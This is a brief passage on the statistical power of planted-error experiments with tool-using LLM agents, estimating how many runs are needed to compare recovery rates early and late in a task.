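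Experiments with planted errors need more runs because each run shows only whether the agent recovered. Distinguishing a recovery rate of 30% late in a task from 20% early on takes about 290 runs at each depth. Finding out whether a test suite raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points more late than early would take about 600 runs in each of four conditions, or 2,400 in all. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* ran most of its models once on each of 200 tasks with this kind of planted error, at a single depth.
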